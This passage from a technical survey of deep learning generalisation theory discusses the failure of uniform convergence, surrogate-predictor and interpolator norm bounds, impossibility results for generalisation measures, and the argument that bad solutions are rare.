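Each moved input is only 0.1 away from the original, while two random inputs are typically at least 1.4 apart. The decision boundary can therefore bend around every training input and still be in the right place almost everywhere else. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn boundaries like this, which are simple on a large scale but have tiny fluctuations near the training data. Their neural network proof covers only an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and fixed hidden weights.

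Uniform convergence does not fail for all two-layer ReLU networks. Lei and Xie's 2026 bounds were non-vacuous (below 1) on two image tasks, although those networks were trained only briefly. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with weight decay, and Nagarajan repeats this caveat in the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021).

As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, the construction does not contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. The theorem concerns learning from every possible data source, while the construction concerns one algorithm on one source.

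### Gaps in the harmless direction

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that the failure in this construction is harmless, because the classifier has low test error and high error only on S′. A guarantee of low test error only has to rule out the opposite case, a classifier with high test error and low training error. Every classifier in the smallest class has low test error, so a one-sided guarantee holds trivially.

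Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, but say that the existing techniques all produce such bounds. This is true of Rademacher complexity. Flipping all the random signs leaves it unchanged, so the symmetrisation argument bounds the worst gap in both directions by the same number. If the harmless gap can be close to 1, the bound on the harmful gap must be at least that large.

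Even with a one-sided argument, the norm-to-margin ratio would not explain generalisation in this example. Suppose we keep only the noise part of w. The resulting classifier guesses at random on new examples, but it fits the training set with margin about 32 and has length about 5.7√n. Its norm-to-margin ratio is 0.177√n, compared with 0.167√n for the good classifier. Any valid bound that depends only on this ratio and n must therefore be at least one half at 0.177√n, and to be accurate it would have to drop almost to zero at 0.167√n.

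### Bounding a nearby predictor

A different reply keeps two-sided uniform convergence but applies it to something other than the trained predictor. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, introduce a surrogate g that resembles the trained predictor f but depends less on the details of the training set. The gap then splits into three parts:

L(f) − L̂(f) = [L(f) − L(g)] + [L(g) − L̂(g)] + [L̂(g) − L̂(f)]

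Uniform convergence has to bound only the middle part. The surrogate may fit the training data somewhat worse than f does, because the last part accounts for the difference.

One of their examples resembles the construction above. The inputs are random strings of 41 bits, each labelled by whether most of its bits are 1. (Their version uses an even number of bits, which allows ties.) An artificial learner mislabels any string made by flipping every bit of a training string, unless the flipped string is also in the training set. It labels all other strings correctly. With 1,000 training examples, its error is below one in a billion, but it gets the flipped copy of its training set entirely wrong, so uniform convergence fails.

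The surrogate makes its predictions as if the first k bits of every training string had been redrawn at random. On average this leaves the error on new strings unchanged, but the surrogate now rarely mislabels the flipped copy. With k = 20, the theorem bounds the original learner's expected error by about 0.7%.

Their other example is linear regression with more features than examples, using the smallest-norm fit that matches the noisy labels exactly. The surrogate is the fit to the same examples with the noise removed from the labels. Nobody could compute it, but the proof only needs it to exist. Negrea and colleagues prove that uniform convergence fails for the original fit and holds for the surrogate under suitable conditions. Bounding the difference between the two fits takes a separate calculation specific to least squares, so uniform convergence supplies only part of the explanation.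 They give no surrogate for a trained ReLU network.

### Norm bounds for exact linear fits

The third way out is to compare only predictors with zero training error. Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro suggested this in 2020, and Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, turned it into a general theorem for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. ("Interpolators" are predictors that fit the training data exactly.) With high probability, every exact fit w of length at most B has

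mean squared error ≤ (1 + γ) B² E‖x‖² / n

provided that B is at least the length of the true coefficient vector. In this formula γ is a correction that goes to 0 as n grows, not a margin.

This has the same form as the usual norm bound, squared, but the constant in front is 1. The constant matters because the labels contain noise with variance σ², so no predictor can have an error below σ². With an extra factor of 2, the bound would approach 2σ² at best and could not show that the fit approaches the best possible error.

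For example, suppose that y depends on one feature of variance 1 with coefficient 0.71, that σ² = 0.5, and that there are 10,000 examples. Add 100 million irrelevant features with a total variance of 100. The exact fit of smallest norm uses these features to memorise the noise, so its norm is up to about 7.8, eleven times that of the true coefficients. A refined version of the theorem counts only the variance of the irrelevant features. Without its correction factors, the bound is 7.8² × 100/10,000, or about 0.61, close to the minimum of 0.5. The bound can be accurate here even though the norm grows as √n, because the memorised noise contributes exactly σ² to the bound.

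The theorem covers all exact fits of low norm, so unlike the surrogate argument, it supports the view that low norm is what matters for generalisation. Koehler and colleagues also cite a related analysis of random-feature models in which restricting the class to interpolators gives a non-vacuous bound. They describe extending this work to deep networks as a remaining challenge. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also notes that the positive results require either a surrogate or a restricted problem.

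Bartlett and Long's own theorem looks like a contradiction. It covers any bound on the excess error (error minus σ²) of the same smallest-norm fit, provided the bound uses only the learned predictor, n and δ. Suppose such a bound is valid for a broad family of data sources and does not get much worse with a little more data. Then for some harmless-looking source, the bound stays above a constant at most sample sizes, while the true excess error falls as 1/√n.

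Their proof compares two sources of data. In the first, the inputs are Gaussian and never repeat. In the second, a finite pool of inputs is drawn first, and the training sample and test examples are then drawn from it with replacement. If the sample is as large as the pool, about 37% of the pool appears in it exactly once. At each of these inputs the fit matches a single noisy label, so its expected error there is 2σ² instead of σ². The excess error is therefore at least 0.37σ², so the bound has to be large for the pool. It has to be large for the Gaussian source too, because the smallest-norm fit depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each, and Bartlett and Long adjust the Gaussian source's label noise so that these have the same distribution in both.

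This theorem does not apply to the bound of Koehler and colleagues, because their bound uses the fact that training error is zero and limits the gap instead of the excess error. They also assume Gaussian inputs, which excludes the pool. Both theorems cover only linear models.

### Why no measure is accurate everywhere

A more general impossibility result, from *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023), does apply to two-layer ReLU networks. It covers any estimate of the true error that depends only on the class, the trained classifier and the training set. If the class has VC dimension V and the number of training examples n is at most V/2, no such estimate can be reliably within about 1/8 of the true error for all algorithms and all data sources, even when the labels have no noise.

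The proof constructs two situations in which the estimate is based on the same evidence. The proof uses the same kind of data source as the earlier worst-case argument for the VC bound, in which coin tosses label V shattered points.

1. One algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and returns it whenever it fits the training data. Its error is 0.
2. Another algorithm returns a random labelling that fits the training data. As in that argument, its error is about 1/4 or more.
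3. Given the training set, the true labelling is itself equally likely to be any labelling that fits. The pair of training set and classifier therefore has the same distribution in both situations.
4. The estimate depends only on this pair, and no number is within 1/8 of both 0 and 1/4.

The condition on V is easy to meet. The construction of Bubeck and colleagues shows that 104 hidden units are enough for 1,024 input coordinates and 13,007 examples. Gastpar and colleagues list path-norm and margin bounds among those they think the theorem covers.

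Inputs spread evenly over a sphere, with labels given by a half-space, illustrate the problem for margins. An algorithm that happens to favour the correct half-space makes no errors, but many inputs lie close to the boundary. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the 5th percentile of the margin is about 0.002 for a weight vector of length 1, and the middle term of the linear margin bound is about 32.

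Letting the estimate depend on the algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns some rules well, and the class contains other rules that often produce the same training sets, then no estimate of the algorithm's error is accurate for all the rules. In their main example, the inputs are vectors of d numbers modulo 11, and the label is a weighted sum of these numbers modulo 11. With fewer than d examples, many rules fit the data. For algorithms that favour a suitable subset of the rules, no estimate is within 0.45 of the true error with probability above 0.6 across all the rules. Tossing a coin to choose between the two possible errors, 0 and 10/11, succeeds with probability 0.5. The task is artificial, although some specially designed networks can learn the version modulo 2.

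The theorems rule out a bound that accurately estimates the error of overparameterised networks in every setting. They do not show that a given bound is loose for gradient descent on photographs, and they allow accurate bounds that rely on assumptions about the data or the algorithm, such as Koehler and colleagues' bound, which assumes Gaussian inputs. Gastpar and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions with every bound they propose, while acknowledging that others may not consider accuracy in all settings important. The path-norm bound still lacks such an assumption, which would have to explain why ordinary training on real data leads to a low norm-to-margin ratio.

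### The possibility that bad solutions are rare

One alternative explanation doesn't use a norm. A classifier with true error E fits all n independent examples with probability (1 − E)^n. With 100 examples, this is about 13% for an error of 2% and about two in ten billion for an error of 20%. Even if weights with 20% error are a million times as common as weights with 2% error before training, those with 2% error are about 650 times as common among the weights that fit the data.

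Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, develop this into a bound. Let g be the share of all weight settings whose error is within ε/2 of the lowest achievable. Comparing average volumes over training sets, the settings that fit the data but have an error at least ε above the lowest make up a share of at most

(1/g) e^(−εn/2)

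The number of weights enters only through g. With ε = 0.1 and g as small as one in ten billion, about 550 examples bring the share of bad solutions below 1%. Going from average volumes to the average share for individual training sets requires a further condition, roughly that bad solutions do not make up a smaller share when more weight settings fit the data.

A follow-up, *Rethinking Generalization of Classifiers in Separable Classes Scenarios and Over-Parameterized Regimes* (Martinetz, Linse and Martinetz, 2024), compared this approach with VC dimension on points in the plane that a line separates. The comparison was of how many examples are needed to keep the probability of an error rate above 10% to at most one in four. For a line through the origin, the VC bound requires 363 examples and their bound requires 60, while about 8 were enough in practice. For a polynomial classifier with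 65 weights, the VC bound requires 8,592, while about 16 were enough.

The account contradicts the view of Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014 that the vast majority of solutions with zero training error would generalise badly. It can accommodate random labels, because every classifier then has the same true error and fitting the data does not favour better ones. The mathematics applies to two-layer ReLU networks as to any other architecture, but one has to know how errors are distributed over the weights before training, and g could be far smaller than one in ten billion for a hard task. To predict the result of training, one must also assume that the algorithm is equally likely to pick any solution that fits. Under that assumption, two training methods that both reach zero training error with the same architecture and data should generalise equally well on average, so the account cannot explain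 why some methods consistently do better.
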